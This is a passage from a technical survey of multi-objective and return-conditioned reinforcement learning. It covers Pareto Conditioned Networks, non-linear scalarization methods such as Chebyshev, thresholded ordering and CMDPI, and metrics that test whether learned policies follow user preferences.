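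*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem in a single-objective gambling task. One action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contain both actions equally often, a third of the episodes with a reward of 1 came from the gamble. A policy that imitates those episodes gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains more generally that requesting a high return favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average.

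Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that a perfect learner would end up with. If $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, then a request for return $g$ gives

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The policy depends on how often each action appears in the data as well as on how good the action is. Two of their examples, with numbers filled in, show the effect of requesting a return of 1:

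| Choice | Average in the data | Average after requesting 1 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 0.9, or a 10% chance of 1, equally common in the data | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A 90% chance of 1 (a tenth of the data), or a 10% chance of 1 (the rest) | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When one option is a sure 0.9, only the gamble can return exactly 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the gamble. Requesting 0.9 instead would make it take the sure option. In the other case, the only possible returns are 0 and 1, so no request gives the best policy.

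*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and the measure of performance. When the two agree, imitating successful episodes improves the policy, though cautiously. Both rows fit this account. In the second row, the average return is the chance of getting 1, so success and performance agree, and the policy improves from 0.18 to 0.5. A second round, using only new episodes from the improved policy, would raise the average to 0.82. PCN also collects new episodes as it learns, so this caution need not hold it back for long. This argument is less help with the lucky (6, 6), because a user who cares about average returns does not define success as hitting one exact vector.

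Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee for environments that are nearly deterministic. Let $\delta$ be the largest probability that a step departs from its usual result, $\alpha$ the share of episodes in the data with the requested return, and $H$ the number of steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. With unlimited data,

$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return obtained} \;\leq\; \delta \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

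For ten steps and $\delta = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if a tenth of the episodes had the requested return. If only one in a hundred had it, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the total return cannot exceed 10. The bound is therefore weak for the rare, high returns that PCN looks for during training.

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER, which groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group gives no information about chance events. It then replaces each episode's return with its group's average and trains the policy on those averages. This raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a random opponent and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. The best possible average in both games is 1. ESPER handles a single objective, but averaging return vectors would correct the example above by labelling the risky action (0.6, 0.6). The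 correction suits users who judge by average returns, but not those who judge each episode separately.

### Requests that the agent cannot meet

Unlike a weight vector, which is always a valid input, a desired return may be impossible to achieve. Suppose the user requests a treasure worth 5 in five steps, but that treasure is seven steps away. After five steps, the remaining request is (5, 0) with a horizon of 1. After six, it is (5, 1), which would require a positive time reward. No training example contains such an input, so the agent's behaviour from then on depends on how the network generalizes.

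A user can also ask for less than the policy could achieve. PCN trains on some dominated episodes, so if a user asks for a treasure worth 1 in five steps, the submarine may take all five even though it could reach that treasure in one. Training a weight-conditioned policy discourages this, because extra steps lower the weighted sum whenever time has a positive weight.

The user therefore needs to know roughly which returns are attainable. PCN can show them the best returns in its dataset, along with their horizons. But these returns apply only to the starting conditions of the episodes that produced them, and in a stochastic environment some may be due to luck.

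The menu may also lack combinations that the agent could achieve. In the two-choice example from the discussion of generalized policy improvement, the agent chooses between (6, 0) and (0, 4), then between (4, 0) and (0, 6). Suppose the data contain only the episodes that ended with (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the user requests (6, 6) and the agent takes (6, 0), the remaining request is (0, 6), and the data include an example of getting that at the second choice. But they include no example of (6, 6) at the first choice, and the request is equally far from both recorded returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give evidence that return-conditioned learning cannot, in general, join parts of different episodes, even with infinite data. In one of their deterministic examples, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with episode length. Q-learning can join parts of different episodes because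 it updates its estimates one transition at a time. PCN's exploration may eventually produce the missing combination, but this is not guaranteed.

### Epidemics, dams and transport lines

The original PCN chooses from a fixed list of actions. *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) extends it to continuous actions by having the network output the action itself and training it on the squared difference from the recorded action. However, if two very different actions led to the same return, the squared error is lowest at their average, which may not lead to that return.

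PCN has been applied to a model of Belgium's exit from its first lockdown in 2020. Each week, the agent sets how much contact to allow at work, at school and in leisure time, balancing hospital admissions against lost contacts. PCN reached a hypervolume of 0.679 on a deterministic version of the model and 0.674 on a stochastic one, compared with 0.6 for a set of 100 policies with fixed restrictions.

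Reymond and colleagues also tested whether users would get the return they requested, by running each policy several times and comparing its average return with the request. With each objective scaled to its range, the average gap was 0.007 in the deterministic version and 0.024 in the random one. They translate these gaps into 3,633 and 1,059 extra hospital admissions, respectively, but the larger number must belong to the larger gap. Randomness did little harm here, probably because each action's possible results are similar, which lets the agent compensate for a bad week.

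A policy can also achieve the requested return in an unwanted way. Some policies trained on hospital admissions lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over. The simulation ended before most of the resulting admissions occurred, so the return looked good even though infections were rising fast.

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (Chen and Zilka, 2025) used PCN on a stochastic simulator with three objectives: infections, deaths and economic cost. The agent adapted sensibly to different priorities. For example, it used early, strict measures to suppress infections and none when only the economy mattered. But Chen and Zilka filled PCN's initial dataset with a front computed by enumerating interventions, so the experiment does not show that PCN could have found those trade-offs unaided. They also took each front from the non-dominated members of 20 simulated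 runs, which favours lucky runs.

PCN did much worse in an independent test on the Nile. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (2025), Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues modelled monthly releases from four dams over 20 years, with four objectives for Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia. After 200,000 steps, PCN had 10% of the hypervolume of EMODPS, an evolutionary method designed for reservoirs. GPI-LS, which trains on weights, had 68%, and CAPQL had 1%. PCN found more solutions than GPI-LS (51 against 41), but they covered a narrower range of trade-offs. Different runs also found different regions, and Osika and colleagues conclude that exploration is a major difficulty. Exploration may be especially hard for PCN because each new request starts from a return that the agent has already achieved.

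Michailidis and colleagues found that PCN outperformed GPI-LS at planning a public transport line in Xi'an. Each objective was the share of travel demand met for one group of residents, with two to ten groups. They attribute GPI-LS's poor results partly to the short training of 30,000 steps. The two comparisons suggest that PCN learns useful trade-offs quickly, while GPI-LS benefits more from long training, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

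The Xi'an test also contradicts PCN's good results with many objectives on Walkroom. PCN did well with up to six objectives, but its hypervolume collapsed above seven. With more objectives, fewer solutions dominate one another, so PCN has to learn more policies. It learned fewer than ten for up to three objectives and more than 60 for ten objectives.

Michailidis and colleagues' own method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN), keeps only the fairer solutions. It sorts each return vector from smallest to largest and takes running totals, so (8, 0) becomes (0, 8) and (5, 3) becomes (3, 8). The vector (5, 3) then dominates (8, 0), although neither dominated the other before. LCN ended with fewer than ten policies at every number of objectives tested, and its hypervolume was higher than PCN's with more than four objectives. Sorting the returns makes sense when the objectives are benefits to different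 groups on a common scale, but it would make little sense for litres of fuel and minutes of travel. A parameter lets the user relax the fairness requirement towards ordinary Pareto dominance.

Researchers still use PCN as a baseline. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares new methods with PCN, GPI-LS and envelope Q-learning on a species conservation task.

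### Learning from a fixed dataset

PCN collects its own episodes, but the same training works on recorded data, an approach called offline reinforcement learning that is useful when new experience is expensive or dangerous. The best-known return-conditioned method for this setting is the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from a sequence of past states, actions and desired returns. *RvS* (2021) uses a small ordinary network instead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, RvS matches the Decision Transformer on most simulated-robot datasets, which suggests that conditioning on the return matters more than the type of network.

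*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023) extended both designs to several objectives and introduced D4MORL, a dataset of recorded episodes from six simulated robot tasks. Its models take a weight vector as well as a desired return. The user supplies only the weights, and the program predicts a suitable return from them, so the user does not need to know which returns are attainable.

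Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, replace that prediction with a fixed request. (They are a different group from the designers of envelope Q-learning.) Their model, FP2, rescales returns according to the weights and always requests the maximum, 1 on every objective. It generates short sequences of states and actions by gradually transforming random noise. Training starts on 70% of the D4MORL data and continues on the best episodes, those on the non-dominated front and the next front behind it. A small amount of new data can then adapt the model to unfamiliar preferences or to another robot. The researchers report better results than earlier methods on most D4MORL tasks.

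In a random environment, selecting the best recorded episodes and then requesting the maximum return would favour lucky outcomes. Tests on simulated robots are unlikely to reveal this problem because, as Paster and colleagues point out, the usual locomotion tasks are deterministic or nearly so.

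## Conditioning on non-linear utility functions

Pareto Conditioned Networks reach points in concave regions of the Pareto front by taking a desired return as input. The designer can instead keep the weights as input and replace the weighted sum with a non-linear utility function that can select those points.

### Chebyshev scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}^*$, usually the best value attainable on each objective separately:

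$$C(\mathbf{v}; \mathbf{w}) = \max_i\, w_i\,(z^*_i - v_i)$$

Lower scores are better. For A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10), the ideal point is (10, 10). A falls short of it by 0 on the first objective and 10 on the second, so at equal weights it scores 5. B falls short by 6 on both objectives and scores 3, and C scores 5, so B is the best of the three. B remains the best for any weight on the first objective between 0.375 and 0.625.

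The same rule can select any Pareto-optimal vector $\mathbf{p}$ that lies below the ideal point in every objective. Setting each weight in proportion to $1/(z^*_i - p_i)$ makes all the weighted shortfalls of $\mathbf{p}$ equal. Another policy could then score lower only if it had a smaller shortfall on every objective, but it would then dominate $\mathbf{p}$, which is impossible because $\mathbf{p}$ is Pareto-optimal. This holds for any shape of front, including its concave parts.

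Qiu and colleagues recommend Chebyshev scalarization for separating tied policies. They also compared it with the Pareto suboptimality gap, which measures how far a policy is from being undominated. A policy with a gap of zero is good, but the gap gives the user no way to choose among such policies. Chebyshev scalarization covers all the Pareto-optimal policies, deterministic or randomized, and lets the user choose among them through the weights.

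The rule has two weaknesses. First, a policy worth (4, 7) also scores 3 at equal weights, so the rule treats it as no better than B, even though it dominates B. Second, the effect of a weight depends on the ideal point. On the line from A to C, equal weights select (5, 5), but if the designer wrongly sets the ideal point at (20, 10), they select (10, 0). *GraphAllocBench* estimates the ideal point from the best values found so far and rescales the objectives by those values, so finding a better value changes both the ideal point and the scaling. The paper acknowledges that this may make training less stable.

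### Smoothing the maximum

Smooth Chebyshev scalarization replaces the maximum with a logarithm of summed exponentials, which lets every objective affect the score:

$$u(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w}) = -\tau \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(z^*_i - v_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

Higher scores are better here, and $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. As $\tau$ approaches zero, $-u$ approaches the ordinary Chebyshev score. With $\tau = 1$ and equal weights, (4, 7) scores −3.20 and (4, 4) scores −3.69, so the two no longer tie.

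Too much smoothing undoes the benefit. These are the scores at equal weights:

| $\tau$ | A and C | B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5.00 | −3.07 | B |
| 1 | −5.01 | −3.69 | B |
| 5 | −6.57 | −6.47 | B |
| 10 | −9.74 | −9.93 | A and C |

The rule no longer selects B once $\tau$ exceeds about 6.1. For very large $\tau$, it ranks policies by their weighted sums and again misses points in concave regions of the Pareto front. The right amount of smoothing depends on the scale of the objectives, so the designer may have to tune it for each problem.

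### Thresholds instead of weights

A delivery company might want at least 95% of parcels to arrive on time and, once that is achieved, the lowest possible energy use. Thresholded lexicographic ordering expresses preferences with this kind of requirement. It treats all values of the first objective above a threshold $t$ as equal to $t$ and uses the second objective to break ties. With more objectives, each one except the last can have its own threshold.

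If the user puts a threshold of 3 on the first objective, A and B meet it and C does not. B is then selected because it scores 4 on the second objective, while A scores 0. Raising the threshold to 5 selects A, and lowering it to 0 selects C. A threshold can therefore select a concave point without needing an ideal point.

*gTLO* makes the threshold an input to a deep Q-network, so one network can serve many thresholds. In one of its test tasks, the concave map of Deep Sea Treasure, a threshold of 20 on treasure followed by the shortest time leads to the treasure worth 24, which no weighted sum selects. Deep Sea Treasure suits this approach because the submarine collects its treasure all at once at the end, so it doesn't have to track progress towards the threshold. The method has problems in the many other tasks that give rewards gradually.

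### The utility of a sum is not the sum of utilities

The Bellman equation needs scores that add up across steps, and non-linear utilities generally do not:

$$u(\mathbf{r} + \gamma \mathbf{V}) \neq u(\mathbf{r}) + \gamma\, u(\mathbf{V})$$

Suppose an agent reaches a state after collecting either (6, 0) or (0, 6), and now chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The user judges an episode by its worse objective:

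| Collected so far | Total after choosing (4, 0) | Total after choosing (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | (10, 0), worth 0 | (6, 4), worth 4 |
| (0, 6) | (4, 6), worth 4 | (0, 10), worth 0 |

The best action depends on the reward the agent has already collected. A policy that sees only the current state must act the same way in both cases, so it chooses the wrong action in one of them. Chebyshev scalarization with equal weights and an ideal point of (10, 10) gives the same best action in each case.

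### A sensible local choice that ends badly

Random outcomes cause a further problem, which Vamplew and colleagues demonstrate with a small trading task. A trader carries goods to another planet and brings the payment home. Each leg offers three routes:

| Route | Outward leg: success, average time | Return leg: success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
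| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

A failure ends the trip. The user wants at least 88% of trips to succeed and, subject to that, the shortest average time.

A Q-learning agent that uses thresholded ordering works backwards from the return leg. It chooses the direct route for that leg because this route is faster than the indirect one and its 90% chance of success is above the threshold. With a direct return, the chance of completing the whole trip is 90% if the agent goes out indirectly, 81% if it goes out directly and 76.5% if it teleports out. Only the indirect outward route meets the threshold, so the agent takes it, giving a success rate of 90% and an average time of 12 + 7.9 = 19.9.

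Reversing the two routes, by going out directly and returning indirectly, also succeeds 90% of the time but takes only 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 on average. The agent has therefore learned a dominated policy, even though all its value estimates are correct. This happens because it applies the threshold for the whole trip to the return leg alone. After a direct outward leg, the return leg needs a success rate of at least 0.88/0.9, or about 98%, which the agent cannot determine from the value of the return leg.

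Estimation errors add to the problem, because a route that succeeds 90% of the time will appear to miss the threshold if the agent estimates its success rate at 87%. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* tested several variants of Q-learning and of the reward design and found limitations in all of them, with noisy value estimates a major cause.

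### Adding the collected reward to the state

The right remedy depends on whether the user judges single episodes (ESR) or the average over many (SER). For single episodes, the program can add the reward collected so far, $\mathbf{c}_t$, to the state. It then pays the agent the change in utility at each step:

$$r'_t = u(\mathbf{c}_{t+1}) - u(\mathbf{c}_t)$$

These scalar rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode minus a constant, so the agent is maximizing an ordinary sum and the Bellman equation applies again. In the example with (6, 0), choosing (0, 4) gives a reward of 4 and choosing (4, 0) gives 0, which correctly favors (0, 4).

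The amount of training required is a larger problem. If each of two objectives can have 100 different running totals, every original state becomes up to 10,000 states. A neural network can generalize across similar totals, but it still has to train on enough of them. The rewards can also be zero for a long time. Under the worse-objective rule, for example, they stay at zero until both objectives have earned something.

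This remedy does not solve the trading task. The user's threshold applies to the share of trips that succeed, and a trader who has survived the outward leg has no record of the trips that failed.

### Optimizing over whole policies

When users apply their utility function to average returns, the algorithm can optimize the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state. If the utility function is concave, as smooth Chebyshev scalarization is, this is a convex optimization problem, so every local optimum is also a global optimum.

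The trading task becomes a linear program because the threshold is a linear constraint. The optimal policy takes the indirect route outward with probability 0.2, teleports otherwise, and always returns indirectly. Its success rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 88%, and its average time is 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 11.2, which is faster than any deterministic policy that meets the threshold. If the user requires a deterministic policy, the set of options is no longer convex and this method does not apply.

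A linear program needs known transition probabilities. Qiu and colleagues instead give an algorithm that learns them, based on the fact that a maximum equals the best weighted average:

$$\max_i\, w_i\,(z^*_i - V^{\pi}_i) = \max_{\boldsymbol{\lambda}} \sum_i \lambda_i\, w_i\,(z^*_i - V^{\pi}_i)$$

The entries of $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ are non-negative and sum to one. With $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ fixed, the right side is a weighted sum, so ordinary reinforcement learning can improve the policy. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ to give more weight to the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. The number of episodes needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many episodes.

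A second version explores the environment once, without any preference, and then computes a policy for each of any number of weight vectors from the same data. Both guarantees apply to randomized policies in problems with finitely many states and actions.

### One return for every weight vector

A conditioned policy also needs each weight vector to determine a single best return vector. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that, under smooth Chebyshev scalarization, each vector of positive weights has exactly one best average return vector, which is Pareto-optimal. Conversely, every Pareto-optimal return vector is best for some vector of positive weights. Both results hold when the agent may randomize and the problem has finitely many states and actions.

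The optimal return vector is unique because maximizing $u$ means minimizing $\sum_i \exp(w_i(z^*_i - v_i)/\tau)$, which is strictly convex in $\mathbf{v}$. If two different return vectors were both optimal, their average would do better, and a randomized policy can achieve that average. Several policies may still produce the optimal return vector.

Kubo and colleagues also prove that the best return changes continuously with the weights. This result requires a minimum weight $\delta > 0$ on every objective and an ideal point strictly above every attainable value. For the line between A and C, with an ideal point of (11, 11) and $\tau = 1$, the best return is $(x, 10 - x)$, where

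$$x = 12w - 1 + \log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

until it reaches an endpoint. Changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the return from (5, 5) to (5.16, 4.84), whereas a weighted sum would jump to (10, 0).

The theorem gives little indication of how gradual the change will be. Its Lipschitz bound limits the change in the return to a constant times the change in the weights. With $\delta = 0.1$, the proof's formula gives a constant of about 65 million for this example, while the actual rate near equal weights is about 16 per unit of $w$.

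### Reaching that return step by step

Kubo and colleagues turn this into a learning method called concave mirror descent policy iteration (CMDPI). For each weight vector, the program repeats these steps:

1. It calculates the average return of the current policy.
2. It finds how much a small improvement in each objective would raise the utility, and uses these slopes as temporary weights.
3. It combines the rewards with the temporary weights and improves the policy, with a penalty for moving away from the previous one.

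In the third step, $Q_{k+1}$ gives the action values for the weighted reward, including the penalty. The new policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q_{k+1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means smaller changes.

Suppose the agent chooses once between A and C and currently picks A 80% of the time, for an average of (8, 2). With equal weights, an ideal point of (10, 10) and $\tau = 1$, the temporary weights are about 0.02 and 0.48. Without a penalty, the agent would switch entirely to C, then entirely back to A, and so on. With $\alpha = 10$, its average return moves steadily towards (5, 5):

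| Update | Average return |
|---|---|
| Start | (8.0, 2.0) |
| 1 | (7.2, 2.8) |
| 2 | (6.3, 3.7) |
| 3 | (5.6, 4.4) |
| 4 | (5.2, 4.8) |

The penalty in CMDPI depends on the previous policy, so it shrinks as the policy converges, whereas CAPQL's entropy bonus biases the final result. Kubo and colleagues prove that the gap in utility after $k$ updates is at most a constant divided by $k$.

A test on a known problem with four states, two actions and two objectives compared three methods using 100 weight vectors. The weighted sum found only the corners of the Pareto front. CAPQL found points between them but with a bias, and CMDPI covered the front more evenly.

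### Tests with neural networks

The neural version of CMDPI trains one actor and one critic for all weight vectors. Kubo and colleagues tested it on eight tasks with discrete actions, using two million steps and eight seeds per task. PCSAC is their simpler variant, which uses smooth Chebyshev scalarization with an entropy bonus instead of the penalty. PreCo adjusts the gradients when objectives conflict. The table gives average ranks among the six methods, where 1 is best:

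| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 ± 0.33 | 3.12 ± 0.54 | 3.25 ± 0.47 |
| PCSAC | 3.00 ± 0.72 | 3.50 ± 0.74 | 2.62 ± 0.62 |
| PreCo | 3.75 ± 0.54 | 3.38 ± 0.57 | 4.75 ± 0.46 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 ± 0.69 | 3.62 ± 0.67 | 2.38 ± 0.69 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 ± 0.33 | 3.50 ± 0.49 | 3.25 ± 0.44 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 ± 0.36 | 3.88 ± 0.53 | 4.75 ± 0.35 |

CMDPI clearly leads in hypervolume, although ranks do not show by how much. The ranks for expected utility are too close to separate the methods. This is unsurprising if the measure averages weighted sums, as it usually does, because points between the corners of the front then add nothing to it. Sparsity is the measure closest to the dense coverage expected from the theory, and CMDPI ranks only in the middle on it. But sparsity is unreliable, since a method that extends the front can also widen the gaps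 between its solutions.

Kubo and colleagues did not use the full method for continuous actions because the penalized update is harder to keep stable there. Instead, they tested PCSAC on eight simulated-robot tasks. Among four methods that learn without a model of the environment, it tied with COLA for the best hypervolume rank (2.00). Among three methods that learn a model, it had the best rank on both hypervolume and expected utility (1.25), ahead of a version of CAPQL (1.75).

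These results support the algorithms more than the theorems, which do not cover neural networks. The neural version also differs from the theory in the second step, where its published equations calculate the temporary weights from the critic's estimate at each sampled state instead of the average return of the whole policy. That estimate leaves out the rewards already collected, so the neural version may have the same flaw as Chebyshev Q-learning.

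### Failed attempts with PPO

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced D3PO, reports four unsuccessful attempts to build non-linear rules into PPO. The attempts were:

- **A smooth maximum of the PPO objectives.** This replaced the weighted sum of the clipped terms with a log-sum-exp. Strong settings made training unstable, and weak ones behaved like a weighted sum.
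- **A bonus for distance from a target.** This added the gap between a known good return and the critic's estimate to each advantage. The gap is the same for every action in a state, so it gives no information about which action to take.
- **Weights based on Nash bargaining.** This gave each objective a weight inversely proportional to its margin over a worst-case value. When a margin is small, a slight error in the critic changes the weight a lot. If the margins are 8 and 2, the second objective gets 80% of the weight, but if the critic estimates the 2 as 0.5, it gets 94%.
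- **A rule that switches on and off.** This used the non-linear rule only where PPO was not clipping. The objective changed abruptly whenever an action crossed the clipping boundary.

The paper attributes the problem to a mismatch with PPO's clipping threshold, which is based on the assumption that the size of an update is proportional to the advantage. It concludes that designers should look for concave regions by changing the network or the sampling, without changing the PPO objective.

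This conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The paper gives no figures for these attempts, and the first one did not test a non-linear utility of the returns. PPO's advantages measure improvement over the critic's expectation, and after the usual normalization they average zero for every objective. At the start of each update, the smooth maximum therefore gives every objective the same extra factor, however far its return is from the ideal. CMDPI instead computes its temporary weights from the returns themselves. The D3PO paper also tried Nash weights based on a more stable, global estimate of value, but rejected them because they were no longer adaptive enough. CMDPI's theory requires such a global estimate.

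*GraphAllocBench* also shows that PPO can learn with a non-linear scalarization rule. Its agent applies smooth Chebyshev scalarization to the rewards before PPO calculates advantages, so PPO's clipping works as usual. This is easier than it would be in other tasks because each step's reward depends on the city's current resource allocation and the benchmark evaluates only the final allocation, so the agent doesn't need to add up rewards before applying the utility function.

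### Fronts with gaps

*GraphAllocBench* includes fronts that are concave, broken into segments or both. The table gives the share of the ideal hypervolume that each method reached on four of its problems. Pareto Set Learning (PSL) uses a hypernetwork to generate policies:

| Problem | PPO with smooth Chebyshev | PSL | PD-MORL | Envelope Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: abrupt changes in reward | 0.696 | 0.943 | 0.608 | 0.385 |
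| 2b: several segments, local optima | 0.599 | 0.912 | 0.676 | 0.548 |
| 1c: concave, with sparse rewards | 0.282 | 0.211 | 0.136 | 0.065 |
| 3b: five objectives, sparse rewards | 0.295 | 0.197 | 0.013 | 0.112 |

The PPO agent did best on the two hardest problems but recovered less than a third of the hypervolume on either. On 2b, it often settled on a local optimum and did worse than PSL and PD-MORL. Its results on 1c also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.213 over five seeds.

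The published formulas for problem 1c show why it is hard. The agent decides how much to produce for each of two demands. If it produces nothing for the first, its production for the second gives these rewards:

| Units produced | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 4.36 |

The agent must give up nearly all of the first objective before it gains anything on the second. Producing one to five units is worse than producing none, so the front has a wide gap. The PPO agent often stopped inside this gap, and only 54% of its solutions on this problem were not dominated by another of its solutions.

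The continuity theorem does not help here because it relies on randomized policies, whose average returns can fill such a gap. The benchmark instead runs each policy deterministically and scores its final allocation. As the weights change, the best allocation jumps from one side of the gap to the other. A network that responds smoothly to its inputs tends to produce allocations in between, all of which are wasteful on this problem.

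## Measuring whether the policy follows the preference

Suppose an agent has learned two solutions, (10, 0) and (0, 10), but swaps them, returning (0, 10) when the first objective has more weight and (10, 0) when the second does. The table compares this agent with one that matches them correctly and one that ignores the weights and always returns (5, 5). Each agent receives ten requests, with weights on the first objective from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. The reference point for hypervolume is (−1, −1).

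| Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Utility achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 21 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Swapped | 21 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Always (5, 5) | 36 | 5 | 5 |

The first two agents have the same hypervolume and expected utility because they produce the same set of outcomes. The agent that ignores its users even has the highest hypervolume. The last column averages the weighted sum that each user actually gets, and the swapped agent scores lowest on it. The coverage ratio and the $\varepsilon$-indicator would not detect the swap either. Adaptation error would, but computing it requires the true CCS, which is usually unknown.

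Researchers use the name "expected utility" for both of the last two columns. The first takes the best weighted sum in the set for each user. The second uses $\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{w})$, the value vector that the policy achieves when it receives $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{\text{achieved}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}(\mathbf{w})\big]$$

*Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and de las Heras Molins and colleagues use the first, while Bonin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use the second. The latter group cites de las Heras Molins's paper as a precedent, although the formulas differ. The gap between the two versions is itself useful because it is the average amount that users lose when the policy does not give them the best of its own solutions. For the swapped agent, that loss is 5.

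### Swaps and unreliable answers in practice

Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022), in *PD-MORL*, begin by training their agent separately at a few fixed weight vectors. On a two-objective hopper, those runs ended with the following returns:

| Weights | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1,778 | 4,971 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1,227 | 1,310 |
| (0, 1) | 3,533 | 3,165 |

A user who cared only about the first objective would get about twice as much of it by asking for the second, and one who cared only about the second would also do better by asking for the first. Basaklar and colleagues acknowledge that these solutions represent the front poorly and suggest tuning the hyperparameters. Each run produced a separate policy, so this is not a failure of conditioning, but swapping the policies' preference labels would leave the hypervolume unchanged.

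Hypervolume depends only on a policy's non-dominated outcomes. On one five-objective problem in *GraphAllocBench*, Pareto Set Learning reached 99.4% of the ideal hypervolume, although 78% of its outcomes were dominated by others from the same policy. A user who makes a single request will probably get one of the dominated outcomes.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless use hypervolume to check that their humanoids respond to preferences. They calculate that a policy scoring 0.5 on all five objectives, whatever the request, would have a hypervolume of about 0.03, and all their policies in ProtoMotions exceeded 0.10. But a policy that ignored the request and scored 0.7 on every objective would reach 0.17, higher than three of their four methods. Their separate tests, which vary one weight at a time, are much better evidence.

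### Sparsity and cosine similarity

To calculate sparsity, the measure of gaps between solutions, the program sorts the $N$ solutions separately on each objective, squares the differences between neighbours, and adds them up:

$$\mathrm{SP}(F) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \big(F^{j}_{i} - F^{j}_{i+1}\big)^2$$

$F^{j}_{i}$ is the $i$-th value in the sorted list for objective $j$. Lower sparsity is supposed to be better, because a dense set gives users a finer choice. The obedient and swapped agents both have a sparsity of 200. A policy that returns only (5, 5) and (5.1, 4.9) has a sparsity of 0.02, although it offers hardly any choice. Sparsity also changes with the units and the number of solutions. On the ant task, Basaklar and colleagues got a hypervolume 18% higher than PG-MORL's but twice the sparsity, and they conclude that the two measures are "rather limited".

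Cosine similarity does take the request into account. It compares the direction of the weight vector with the direction of the returns:

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

Averaged over the ten requests, the obedient agent scores 0.92 and the swapped agent 0.33, so this measure detects the swap. But the agent that always returns (5, 5) scores 0.88, nearly as high as the obedient agent, because a central direction is never far from any request. The measure does not depend on the size of the returns, so (1, 0) scores the same as (10, 0). It also does not show which objective an error favours, so at equal weights (8, 2) and (2, 8) score the same.

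Matching the direction of the returns to the direction of the weights is often the wrong target. Basaklar and colleagues, who use cosine similarity in training, give an example with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and two actions worth (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 10). The weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, which favours the second action, but multiplying each sum by its cosine similarity gives 0.68 and 0.13, which favours the first. They see this as a correction for objectives on different scales. If the weights are prices, though, the second action was right and the correction makes the user worse off. They also recognize that Pareto-optimal solutions may not line up with their weights, so they adjust the weight vectors to match the solutions from their initial runs.

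In *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report significantly better controllability than earlier methods on tasks with up to six objectives. According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, Yang and Zhou's team measured controllability with cosine similarity.

### The ordering score

*GraphAllocBench* uses a simpler test, which checks whether an objective's return rises with its weight. The test raises one weight from 0 to 1 in steps, fills in the others at random, and records the objective's return each time. It then calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the weights and the returns, which is 1 if they have the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The ordering score rescales this correlation to the range from 0 to 1 and averages it over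 all objectives and repetitions, so returns unrelated to the weights score about 0.5.

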